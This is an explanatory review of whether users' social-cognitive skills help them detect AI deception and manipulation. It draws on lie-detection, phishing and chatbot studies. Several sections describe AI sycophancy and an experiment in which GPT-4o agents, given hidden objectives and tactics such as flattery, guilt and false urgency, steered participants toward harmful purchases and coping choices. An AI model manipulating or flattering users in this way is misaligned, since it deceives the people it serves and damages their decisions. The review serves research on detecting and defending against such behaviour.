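# How users' social-cognitive skills affect their detection of AI deception and manipulation

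## What are social-cognitive skills, and what must a user detect?

Social cognition is the set of mental abilities people use to understand other people and social situations. A dinner guest uses it to see that the host is only being polite, and a house buyer uses it to suspect that the estate agent has invented a rival buyer. People differ in these abilities, and psychologists have been trying to measure the differences for about a century.

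People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models, which product to buy, how to treat an ailment or what to say to an angry partner. Anyone who takes advice is exposed to the adviser's incentives, and Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that users may find an AI adviser's objectives hard to identify. Few researchers have measured both social skill and detection in the same people to test the plausible idea that users who read people well are also better at noticing when a chatbot is trying to sell them something. Most conclusions are therefore inferred from research on human liars, written scams and manipulative chatbots. These inferences can easily go wrong when studies use "social skill" or "detection" to mean different things.

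### The skills

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants, feels or intends. Tilkeridou, Moraitou and colleagues (2024), in *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception*, divide it into a cognitive side (thoughts and beliefs) and an affective side (feelings). *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* gives everyday examples of both. An employee uses the cognitive kind when they realise that a colleague who missed the staff meeting can't know about the new procedure. Someone who is happy about a party invitation uses the affective kind when they still see that an uninvited friend is sad.

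Theory of mind also varies in depth, which Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, measure by counting how many times a reasoner switches from one mind to another. "The chatbot wants me to buy the blue headphones" takes one switch. "The chatbot wants me to believe that the red ones break easily" takes two, and recognizing a disguised motive will often require the second. In a set of logic puzzles that Top and colleagues review, most adult participants reasoned at a depth of one.

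Perspective-taking means adopting another person's point of view. According to *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?*, researchers use the term for both the tendency to do this unprompted and the ability to do it accurately. A user may be able to look at a conversation from the other side but never think to do so with a chatbot.

Two further terms come from research on social intelligence. Social awareness is sensitivity to social cues and to other people's motives. Social information processing is the ability to use social information, for instance to predict how others will react. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise emotions in oneself and in others, tell them apart, manage them, and use them to inform one's thinking.

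### How psychologists measure them

The false-belief story is the classic test of theory of mind. A boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where he will look for it. A child who answers "in the drawer" has confused the boy's knowledge with their own. Adults find this trivial, so researchers give them harder tests. In higher-order versions, participants say what one character thinks another character believes. In the Strange Stories, they explain why somebody said something untrue, perhaps as a joke, a white lie or a bluff. In the Hinting Task, described in *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia*, they hear ten short passages in which one character drops a hint, and then explain what that character meant.

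The most popular instrument, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, is less like a chat with an AI than these verbal tests are. It consists of 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes, each with four words such as "distrustful", and the participant picks the word that best fits what the person is thinking or feeling. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) say that more than 1,500 studies have used the test, and they criticise it harshly. The test's creators took the photographs from magazines and wrote the words themselves. They kept an item if at least half of a group of 225 people chose the intended answer and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one, so the answer key records only agreement among raters. When other researchers removed the words and asked participants to describe the eyes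 freely, fewer than a tenth of the answers resembled the key. Higgins and colleagues also reanalysed nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people. In seven of them, success on one photograph was only weakly related to success on another, which would be odd if a single ability drove the score.

Vocabulary may account for much of a person's score on the eyes test. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports a strong link between eyes-test scores and word knowledge. It also explains that researchers keep using the test because healthy adults all score near the top on most alternatives but not on this one. Even a flawless eyes test, though, would measure how well people read eyes, which a text chatbot does not have.

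Theory-of-mind tests do not agree well with one another. In *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) gave 207 young adults a battery of these tests and found mostly very weak correlations, the strongest being between the Strange Stories and higher-order false belief. If a study using one test finds no effect of "theory of mind", the result therefore applies only to that test, and whether the general ability has an effect remains open.

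Social intelligence researchers mostly rely on self-report. Their usual instrument, according to *Quantifying social performance*, is the Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale, a questionnaire of 21 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7 by how well each describes them. Seven statements cover social information processing ("I can predict other peoples' behavior"), seven cover social skills such as getting along with strangers, and seven cover social awareness ("I find people unpredictable", where agreement lowers the score). The subscale names can be misleading. *The role of smartphone app "WhatsApp" on achievement motivation and social intelligence* describes the awareness subscale as the ability to behave as the situation, place and time demand, which is different from noticing motives. Readers therefore need to check the statements in the subscale to interpret a finding that "social awareness"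 predicted something.

*The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence* (O'Connor, Hill and colleagues, 2019) divides tests of emotional intelligence by method into ability tests and trait questionnaires. In ability tests, such as the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, people solve problems with right and wrong answers, for example what someone might feel before a job interview. In trait questionnaires, such as the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire, people describe how they usually behave and how good they think they are with emotions.

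Self-reports and ability tests measure different things. *TIE*, which presents an ability test, describes correlations between trait (self-reported) and ability scores as invariably low. *Measures of empathy and compassion* cites a meta-analysis of 85 studies and 14,327 people in which self-reported cognitive empathy, roughly the understanding of other minds, explained about 1% of the variance in performance on behavioural tasks, a correlation of about 0.1. A person's claim to read others well is therefore weak evidence that they can.

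Specialists disagree about whether to use questionnaires or ability tests. O'Connor and colleagues advise most test users to start with trait questionnaires, which are more reliable and predict everyday behaviour better, because ability tests have disputed scoring and overlap with general intelligence. Robinson (2024), in *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence*, reports a consensus in favour of ability tests, partly because self-report scores are hard to distinguish from personality. Both views have some merit for studying how users detect manipulation. An ability test shows whether users can work out a motive when asked, but in an ordinary chat nobody prompts them to, so the habit of wondering about motives may matter as much as the skill. Still, a questionnaire is not a substitute for a measure of the skill, and studies that treat it as one deserve less weight.

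### Deception, manipulation and sycophancy

Deception is output that produces a false belief in someone and that the speaker selects or intends for that effect. The requirement of selection or intention is contentious when applied to machines. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception without reference to intention. On its definition, a system deceives when its signal gives the receiver a belief at odds with the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model produces false or unfounded content but gains nothing from anyone believing it.

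Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, requires more than a misleading result to call a system deceptive. He imagines a program that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it trades on insider information and one to decide whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, the program trades and hides the trade, but it doesn't select concealment for its effect on anyone. The harm to the user may be the same as if it did, but the difference matters to researchers who score users on detection, because they need to know which conversations were deceptive. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by writing a hidden objective into the chatbot's instructions. A hidden objective is a goal that someone gives to an AI agent, or that the agent acquires in training, without the user's knowledge.

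Manipulation is covert influence toward a goal the user does not know of, often by exploiting a weakness in judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which is open about its goals and gives the listener facts and reasons to weigh. They treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works by deliberately causing a false belief. A manipulator can also use guilt, urgency or charm without saying anything false.

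Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people like agreement, so training can reward agreement by accident, as Smith and colleagues explain. The user then gets a distorted picture of, say, their own business plan, even though nobody intended to mislead them.

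### Three things a user might detect

Studies of "AI deception" often merge three questions: whether the speaker is an AI or a human, whether a claim is false, and whether the speaker has a goal that goes against the user's interests.

Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to sell the blue headphones. When a customer asks for advice, the chatbot lists four real merits of the blue pair, leaves out its poor battery, mentions a real fault of the red pair and compliments the customer on having a good ear. The customer already knows the adviser is an AI, so skill at spotting machine-written text doesn't help. Fact-checking doesn't help either, because every statement about the headphones is true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes more generally that deception can work through true statements and strategic omission. To catch this chatbot, the customer has to ask why it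 mentioned these facts and left out others, and who gains if the customer follows the advice.

A statement can also be false without serving a goal, as when an AI hallucinates a court case, and a source with a goal can be human, like a fraudster. A user might be excellent at one of these judgements and hopeless at another, so a study of one is weak evidence about the others.

Social cognition should matter most for detecting a concealed hostile goal. This is almost by definition a theory-of-mind task, because the user has to infer what the other party wants from what it says and leaves unsaid, and then predict where the conversation is heading. Tilkeridou and colleagues describe theory of mind as important for both producing and detecting deception. Checking a claim instead takes subject knowledge, a search engine and patience. Telling an AI from a human depends largely on familiarity with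 how each writes, though social impressions also matter.

This is only a reason to expect a link. The evidence that Tilkeridou and colleagues draw on concerns people deceiving other people. With a chatbot, it is not obvious whose mental states the user should infer. In the headphone case, the useful inference is about the shop. With sycophancy, there may be no intention to detect, so a user could correctly conclude that nobody means any harm and still be misled.

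### Noticing it and being moved by it

Detection means recognising that deception or manipulation is happening. Susceptibility is how much it changes a person's beliefs or choices, whether or not they notice it. The customer might sense a sales pitch and buy the blue headphones anyway. Another might notice nothing and buy the red pair out of stubbornness or because of the colour. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recognised manipulation but did not change their behaviour.

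Researchers measure susceptibility and detection differently. For susceptibility, they commonly use belief shift, the change in a person's rating of a statement over a conversation. If a user rates "I should take out this loan" at 40 out of 100 before the conversation and 65 after it, the shift is 25 points. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' choices and ratings before and after a chat, and separately examined whether their feedback mentioned an ulterior motive. The researchers never asked about ulterior motives directly, so they couldn't distinguish participants who kept their suspicions private from those who had none.

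Belief shift is also a flawed measure of manipulation because good arguments change people's ratings too. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy instead of manipulative efficacy. A comparison group helps, since a large shift may otherwise show only that people listened. Sabour and colleagues gave some participants a neutral assistant, and Akbulut and colleagues gave some of theirs one-sided information cards instead of a chatbot.

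### Truth bias, and why catching more can mean judging worse

Most people assume that others are honest unless something raises suspicion, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. Truth-default theory, which Top and colleagues summarise, adds that the possibility of deception often does not occur to listeners until something triggers it. A user in that state misses deception because they have not considered it, rather than because they have misjudged the evidence.

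Truth bias complicates the measurement of skill, because the number of manipulative chats a person catches depends on two things. One is sensitivity, how well the person separates manipulative chats from honest ones. The other is response bias, the person's general readiness to call any chat manipulative. Signal detection theory offers a way to pull them apart. Imagine that every chat leaves the user with some degree of unease. Manipulative chats leave more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The user flags every chat whose unease exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations:

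d′ = z(share of manipulative chats flagged) − z(share of honest chats flagged)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula assumes that both curves have the same width.

Three imaginary users each read 100 manipulative and 100 honest chats.

| User | Manipulative chats flagged | Honest chats flagged | Correct out of 200 | d′ |
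|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.10 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 120 | 0.76 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 109 | 1.04 |

For User A, the calculation is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. For User B, it is 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76. B catches 50% more manipulative chats than A because B distrusts most chats, but B is worse at telling manipulative chats from honest ones. If A adopted B's low threshold and flagged 70 honest chats, A would catch about 95 of the manipulative ones. User C shows truth bias. C misses nine in ten manipulations but tells the two kinds of chat apart almost as well as A, and would catch far more with a little more suspicion. Ranking the users by accuracy alone would hide this ability and put C below B.

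A study that shows people only manipulative chats cannot distinguish A from B. B would score higher, and a training course that only made people more suspicious would appear to work. The claim that social skill helps users detect AI deception and manipulation is about d′, the ability to tell manipulative conversations from honest ones, so only studies that include honest conversations can test it. Social skill might also shift the threshold for suspicion in either direction, since a socially confident person could be more trusting or quicker to suspect.

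The sensible threshold depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose one chat in a hundred is manipulative and each user reads 10,000 chats. B raises 7,020 alarms, of which 90 are right. C raises 109, of which 10 are right. C's alarms are worth attending to, but B's are so often false that even B would soon ignore them. Tilkeridou and colleagues call truth bias adaptive because it makes communication possible, but add that it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional deceiver.

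## Do socially skilled people catch more human liars and scammers?

Socially skilled people are mostly no better than others at catching spoken lies. They may do slightly better with written scams, such as a fake bank email meant to steal a password, but few studies of these scams have measured social skill, and those that did relied largely on questionnaires.

### Lies told aloud

In most research on lie detection, volunteers watch or listen to short recordings of strangers, some lying and some telling the truth, and decide which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which is consistent with a truth bias. A judge who flags 47% of lies and 39% of truths has a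 sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, compared with 0.76 for User B, the imaginary reader in the previous section who distrusted most chats.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speaker, had received training or could use aids such as a polygraph. Their figure therefore applies to quick judgments of strangers by untrained people without such aids.

A poor average could hide a few excellent judges. Some psychologists believe such "wizards" exist, and if they do, social skill might set them apart. The same two researchers later reexamined the data to see how much individuals differ. The best judge got about 75% right, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, no better than the luckiest guesser would have done. Experienced judges were no more accurate than novices.

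Another way to look for wizards is to check whether people who do well on some recordings also do well on others. Statisticians measure this consistency with a reliability coefficient, which is near 0 when scores are all luck and 1 when they would repeat perfectly. Researchers usually want about .70. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) report in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* that the reliability of judges' accuracy was .13 in the later analysis, which covered 247 samples.

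Law and colleagues wondered whether understanding a speaker's words masks differences in how well people detect lies, since everyone hears the same story. They played twelve clips of people speaking German to 126 psychology students in Sydney, and discarded the verdicts of three who turned out to be fluent. The speakers discussed topics such as their favourite music, abortion or skipping school, and seven of the clips were lies. Some clips had only sound, some only pictures and some both. The students could judge only from voices, faces and gestures, which should favour people who are good at reading others. They also completed two tests of recognising emotions in faces, several hearing tests, and questionnaires on empathy and personality.

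The students were right 45% of the time, slightly but significantly worse than guessing. In a second study, 117 people in Germany, who could understand the words, were right 56% of the time. The table shows the reliability of four scores in the earlier experiments and in these two groups. A negative value means there was no consistency.

| Score | Earlier experiments | Sydney students | German speakers |
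|---|---|---|---|
| How often a judge is right | .13 | .15 | .03 |
| How often a judge believes the speakers | .43 | −.25 | .29 |
| How often judges are right about a speaker | .67 | .94 | .97 |
| How often judges believe a speaker | .75 | .94 | .97 |

Speakers' scores are much more consistent partly because each averages over a hundred judges, while each judge's score averages only a dozen or so clips. Even after adjustment for this in the Sydney data, the speaker accounts for roughly 11% of the variation in whether a verdict is right, and the judge for 1% or 2%. Some people look honest or shifty whatever they are saying. Only 19% of the students were right about the hardest clip, against 70% for the easiest. The differences between students were about as large as chance would produce. If each student had tossed a coin for twelve clips, their scores would have had a standard deviation of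 about 14 percentage points, and the actual figure was 15.

Students who were better at recognising emotions in faces were slightly worse at catching liars (a correlation of −.19), but this link was no longer statistically significant after Law and colleagues corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. None of their other measures predicted accuracy either. The second study had too little data to answer the question, because only 46 of its participants had taken any tests besides the lie detection one.

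Social skill may still affect how well people catch liars, because a trait can't strongly predict a score that is nearly all luck. With a reliability of .15, even a trait that completely determined people's real skill would correlate at only about .39 with their scores, and a true correlation of .30 would shrink to about .12. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, Law and colleagues would have needed about 160 clips in Sydney to reach a reliability of .70. But a skill that takes 160 attempts to measure reliably will do little for somebody deciding whether to believe one particular stranger.

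### Reading feelings and working out motives

Someone who lies about their favourite music may show no visible signs of lying, because they have little to fear from being caught. Baker, Ten Brinke and Porter (2013) studied much more serious lies in *Will Get Fooled Again*. They showed 116 participants 20 videos of people pleading for the safe return of a missing relative. Half of those pleading were responsible for the disappearance or murder. The participants judged each plea, said how confident they were, listed the cues they had used and rated their own emotional response.

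Participants' total scores for emotional intelligence were unrelated to how well they separated honest pleas from false ones. Unexpectedly, those who scored higher on one component, perceiving and expressing emotion, were worse at telling the pleas apart. Participants with higher emotional intelligence were also overconfident and felt more sympathy for the liars. Baker and colleagues suggest that this sympathy made them gullible.

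The paper's subtitle calls emotionally intelligent people "easily duped", which is too strong because the total score made no difference. The study also used a trait questionnaire, so it may be about people who only believe they are good with emotions. Such people might feel moved by a weeping husband and take that feeling as evidence that he is honest.

*Deception Detection and Truth Detection Are Dependent on Different Cognitive and Emotional Traits* (Stewart, Wright and Atherton, 2018) used the same kind of video with 115 university staff and students, and measured their theory of mind directly. Participants took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, and also read a Hemingway story, "The End of Something", and answered questions about what its characters thought, felt and intended. The story task measures the cognitive side of theory of mind and involves no faces.

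The participants were right about 58% of the honest pleaders and 53% of the liars, and people who were good at recognizing honest pleaders were no better than others at catching liars. People who understood the Hemingway characters better caught slightly more liars. If the researchers scaled the scores in the usual way, someone one standard deviation above average would catch about 56% or 57% of the liars instead of 53%. People with higher scores did not wrongly accuse more of the honest pleaders, which they would have done if they were just more suspicious. Scores on the eyes test did not predict how well people judged either group.

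People who rated themselves as good at perceiving emotions also caught more liars, the opposite of what Baker and colleagues found. This result is the weaker of the two because it reached statistical significance only when the analysis also included people's ratings of how well they manage other people's emotions. These participants' success may also have come partly from suspicion, since they did slightly worse at judging the honest pleaders, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

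Stewart and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and it needs to be replicated. They tested nine traits against lies and truths separately, for 18 tests in total. Three results were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about one, and none of the three would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

A second argument that some observers are more skilled than others is that people who were right about the pleaders in the hardest clips tended to have higher overall scores. But each overall score includes the hard clip itself, so anyone who got it right already has a point that most others lack. The share of people who were right ranged from 20% on the hardest clip to 84% on the easiest. With 20 clips, this overlap alone would put the group that got the hardest clip right about three percentage points ahead of the group that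 got the easiest one right, even if everyone were equally skilled. The observed group averages ranged over only eight points, from 55% to 63%, so the pattern is weak evidence of skill.

Social skill can make people more or less suspicious without improving their judgement, as an earlier experiment reviewed by Stewart and colleagues shows. Sylwester and others showed people clips from a game show in which contestants could cooperate with a partner or betray them. Viewers who were better at reading feelings recognised more of the cooperators but fewer of the traitors. Viewers who were simply more inclined to think well of people would produce the same result.

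The studies of spoken lies give little reason to think that skill at reading emotions protects people from being deceived. The ability to reason about motives looks more promising, but the evidence that it helps comes mainly from one small study.

### People's faith in their own skill

Most people think they can spot a liar. *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities* (Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues, 2023) asked 487 young adults in Switzerland and France, mostly students, whether they could, and 82% said yes. But only 55% said they were right more than half the time. At least a quarter of the participants therefore claimed they could detect lies while estimating that they were right half the time or less.

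In a second study, 386 students rated their ability to detect lies from 0 to 100. Fernandes and colleagues also measured the students' empathy and emotional intelligence, but report other predictors of these ratings. Students rated themselves higher if they had less trust in strangers and in people of other religions or nationalities, or if they tended to present themselves in a flattering light. Someone who claims never to be fooled may just be wary of outsiders. Earlier research they cite found no link between people's confidence in their lie detection and their accuracy.

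Everyday experience does little to correct the belief, because people never discover most of the lies that fool them. Someone who decides how careful to be based only on the lies they remember catching will probably be less careful than they should be.

### Written scams

A scam email is more like a chat with an AI than a televised plea is. The reader gets text without a face or a voice, can reread it, and is usually asked to do something. Security researchers call these emails phishing when the sender tries to trick people into giving away information, clicking a harmful link or opening a harmful attachment.

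*Dark Triad personalities may be easier to scam than you’d think* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Hart, Lambert and Hall of whether manipulative people are themselves easy to manipulate. They gave 461 American undergraduates questionnaires on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use others), and on two parts of social intelligence, social awareness and social information processing. The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting but wrong first answer. Finally, each student rated 12 scam emails on how likely they would be to respond, how trustworthy the email seemed and how persuasive it was. The researchers combined these ratings into one susceptibility score.

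Students with lower social awareness were more susceptible. This held even among students with equal scores on cognitive reflection and social information processing, so the researchers could not attribute it to careful thinking in general. Students who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were also less susceptible. Hart interprets the results to mean that considering other people's motives helps, and he advises readers to think about a sender's intentions before replying. He also says the effects tended to be small.

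Hart and his colleagues also conclude that dark traits make people vulnerable to phishing indirectly, through lower social awareness. Students with darker traits tended to have lower social awareness, and those with lower social awareness were more susceptible. Statisticians call this mediation and measure it by multiplying the two links. Only one trait, a form of narcissism that centres on self-promotion, had a direct link with susceptibility, and that link was small.

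Callousness can be linked to phishing susceptibility indirectly, through lower social awareness, even when no direct link shows up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student one standard deviation more callous than average is 0.30 standard deviations lower in social awareness, and that each standard deviation of lost awareness adds 0.15 to susceptibility. The indirect effect is then 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.045. In a sample of 461, a correlation has to reach about 0.09 to stand out from chance. Both links would be detectable, but their product would be too small to show up as a direct relation between callousness and phishing susceptibility. The finding can therefore be real and still be of little use for predicting who will get scammed. Hart's summary for the press, that people with these traits "were more likely to fall for phishing scams", goes further than his data, since most of the traits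 were not associated with higher susceptibility.

The multiplication also can't show what causes what. The researchers measured everything at about the same time and relied almost entirely on the students' self-reports, so the results could have other explanations, such as a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements. The two social intelligence scores have the same names as those on the Tromsø scale, where agreeing with a statement can lower the score for social awareness. If Hart and his colleagues used that scale, a student who agreed with everything would score low on social awareness, fairly high on dark traits and very high on trust in emails, even if none of the three caused another.

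A bigger problem for studying detection is that all 12 emails were scams. The study therefore doesn't show whether socially aware students can tell a scam from a genuine message or are just more suspicious, like User B.

An ability test gave a similar result to Hart's questionnaire. Among 281 adults aged 18 to 82, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, those who scored higher on ability-based emotional intelligence were less susceptible to scams. The younger half of the sample was more susceptible than the older half, by a little over half a standard deviation. The older participants had above-average emotional understanding, which accounted for part of the age difference. Scores on ability tests overlap with general intelligence, so high scorers may have been better at reasoning about any problem, including scams. However, years of education had almost no relation to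 susceptibility.

Being sociable is different from being socially skilled. Sarno, Harris and Black found that extroverted and agreeable people were more vulnerable to phishing, as PsyPost reports in *Younger, more extroverted and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable to email phishing scams*. Outgoing people who like to help may be more likely to answer a stranger's request. A study that measures "social skill" by how well people get along with others could therefore find that it makes them easier to deceive, even if understanding other people's motives helps protect them.

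### Are some people generally better at spotting digital deception?

In *Untangling the Web of Deceit*, Sarno and Allan (2026) asked a representative sample of people to sort deceptive from legitimate emails, text messages, news headlines, social media accounts and voicemails. People who had trouble telling the two apart in one medium tended to have trouble in the others. This consistency suggests that it is worth looking for a trait that makes people good at spotting scams. With spoken lies, by contrast, judges who did well on one clip were hardly more likely to do well on the next.

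Sarno and Allan included legitimate examples, so their study tested how well people tell deceptive examples from legitimate ones, which Hart's emails could not measure. People with more cognitive reflection and more digital literacy seemed better protected. The study shows that people have lasting differences in this ability and offers two traits that might explain them. Neither trait is specifically social, and the study did not measure social skill.

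Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion*, studied which persuasion tactics work on whom. They surveyed 322 people in Britain and 329 in the Arab Gulf states. Participants imagined that a software developer in their social media group had asked members to install and try his new app. The researchers warned everyone once that such trials might misuse personal information. Each participant then saw 12 versions of the scenario, one with and one without each of six tactics. For popularity, for example, one version said that about 500 members had installed the app and liked it, while the other said that about five had. For likeability, the developer was either kind and good-looking or serious and distant. To remove the effect of being generally trusting, the researchers subtracted each person's willingness to install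 the app without the tactic from their willingness with it.

Popularity had the largest effect, raising willingness by about 2.0 points in the Gulf sample and 1.8 in the British one (the largest possible change was 5). Scarcity raised it by less than 0.2 in both. Participants' personalities mattered far less. Those who agreed more with statements like "I trust my initial feelings about people" were slightly more swayed by popularity, but this explained under 2% of the differences between people in either sample. British participants who like to experience strong emotions were more swayed by a likeable developer, and adding that trait to the analysis raised the share of explained differences from 1.4% to 5.3%. The trait made no difference in the Gulf sample.

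Abuelezz and colleagues did not correct for the number of relations they tested, so some of the small ones may be flukes, though the British result on likeability would survive a strict correction. Their participants were also only imagining what they would do, and the scenarios left open whether the developer, Oliver, was honest, so choosing to install his app was not a failure to detect deception. The study measures susceptibility, and its traits are preferences, not skills, since a person can trust their feelings about others even when those feelings are inaccurate. Who Oliver seemed to be, and how many people seemed to have trusted him already, mattered much more than the participant's personality. Law and colleagues similarly found that the speaker mattered more than the judge in spoken lies.

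### Why motives may be easier to read than faces

If social skill helps people detect scams but not spoken lies, the reason may be that the two provide different kinds of information. Bond and DePaulo describe a stereotype, common around the world, that liars fidget, avoid eye contact and are tormented by guilt. American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour. But most everyday lies cause little distress, and honest people who badly want to be believed can look as anxious as guilty ones. Researchers who pooled studies of 158 possible signs of lying found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest only weakly related.

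Being better at reading emotions is of little use for catching a lie when a liar and an honest person could both feel the same emotion. Someone who watches a father appeal for his missing daughter may correctly see that he is distressed, but he could be distressed because she is gone or because he killed her. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear them than when they can only see them, since listeners can check whether the words make sense.

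Scammers have to ask their targets for something. For example, an email might say that a parcel is being held and that the recipient must enter their card details within the hour to release it. The recipient can ask who would send such a message, what they would gain and why they are in a hurry. The deadline suggests a scam, because a real courier, unlike a thief, has little reason to rush a customer. Answering these questions takes the kind of reasoning that Stewart and colleagues measured with the Hemingway story, and doesn't require reading faces.

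People also need to think to ask whether someone is lying. Fernandes and colleagues list a suspicious motive among the triggers that can end the default assumption of honesty, along with inconsistencies and warnings from third parties. In a lie-detection experiment, the researcher supplies the trigger by announcing that some of the speakers are lying. A person who habitually wonders about other people's motives gains nothing from the habit there, because every participant is already suspicious. No one makes that announcement about the emails in an inbox, so the habit could matter more there than skill at spotting lies. Hart's students were somewhere in between, because being asked to rate an email's trustworthiness is a strong hint that it may be a scam, even if nobody says so.

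Sarno and Allan included voicemails, and people who judged the other media poorly tended to judge voicemails poorly too, even though voicemails are spoken. This suggests that the important difference may not be between speech and writing. Scam calls and scam emails both try to get the target to do something, whereas a student talking about abortion on video asks nothing of the viewer.

This explanation is plausible, but the studies so far would fit equally well if students who are attentive to people are also attentive to technical details. Scam emails often have technical faults, such as a misspelled web address, that anyone who knows where to look can find. Hart and his colleagues controlled for cognitive reflection but not for digital literacy, which Sarno and Allan found to be useful. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure theory of mind and digital literacy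 in the same people, then show them genuine and fraudulent messages without technical faults, so that only the sender's likely motive reveals the fraud.

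## How often do users notice that an AI is manipulating them?

Nobody knows yet how often users notice, because experiments with manipulative chatbots have mostly measured how much people's choices and beliefs change. Few have measured whether people notice the manipulation. The best available clue comes from an experiment in which 154 people each had three conversations with a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them toward a bad choice. When the researchers later asked for general comments, 23 people (15%) wrote something that suggested they had noticed. Others may have noticed without mentioning it.

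### An adviser with a hidden target

In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Sabour and colleagues recruited 233 adults through WeChat and Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. About half took part in Chinese and half in English. The researchers told participants that the study was about personalised AI help with decisions so, unlike volunteers in a lie-detection experiment, they had no warning that anyone might deceive them.

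Half of the participants had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The other half had to respond to low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and a critical boss. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. For the purchases, the good option met the imaginary customer's needs and budget. One harmful option looked like a scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and no way to buy it except by pre-order. Another had unnecessary features and cost too much, and the third was cheap at first but tied the buyer to a subscription. For the emotional problems, the good option was to tackle the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent about it or blame oneself.

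Participants rated each option out of 10, chatted with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. Without telling them, the researchers had randomly assigned each person one of three agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent was instructed to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden objective: it would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of eleven tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

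All three agents received the participant's personality scores. The researchers also instructed the two manipulative agents to work out the participant's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions before choosing a reply. They were therefore instructing these agents to use theory of mind against the participant, who had no comparable information about the agent.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
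|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
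| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The rows on shifts count conversations, and the other rows count people. A harmful shift means that the participant moved from the good option to a bad one, or from one bad option to another. The table here follows the paper's results and tables. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different rates for purchases (62.3% for the hidden objective and 35.8% for the neutral agent), but the manipulative agents did substantial harm on either set of figures. With the hidden-objective agent, the promoted product's average rating rose from 5.5 to 7.0, while the good product's fell from 6.4 to 5.8. With the neutral agent, the good product's average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2.

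These were imaginary purchases of unbranded products, so participants had nothing to lose by following bad advice. They may also have been unusually cooperative, because the researchers promised a bonus to the 10% of participants with the best conversations and most punctual work. People spending their own money might resist more.

### What the comments reveal

At the end of the session, participants answered two open questions, one about whether the agent had been helpful and one about their overall impression. The researchers counted the answers to the second question that mentioned signs of manipulation, such as feeling that the AI had an ulterior motive. These counts aren't detection rates because nobody asked participants directly about ulterior motives. Some participants who mentioned one may also have become suspicious only while writing the comment, after making all three decisions.

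The comments are somewhat informative, because only one of the 79 people with the neutral agent made such a remark. If each remark counts as a flag, people flagged 15% of the manipulative agents and 1.3% of the neutral ones. The sensitivity formula from the first section then gives a d′ of about 1.2 for the group as a whole. This estimate is fragile, since two more remarks about the neutral agent would have lowered it to about 0.7. But as with the imaginary User C, the low number of remarks may reflect a high threshold for suspicion more than an inability to notice manipulation.

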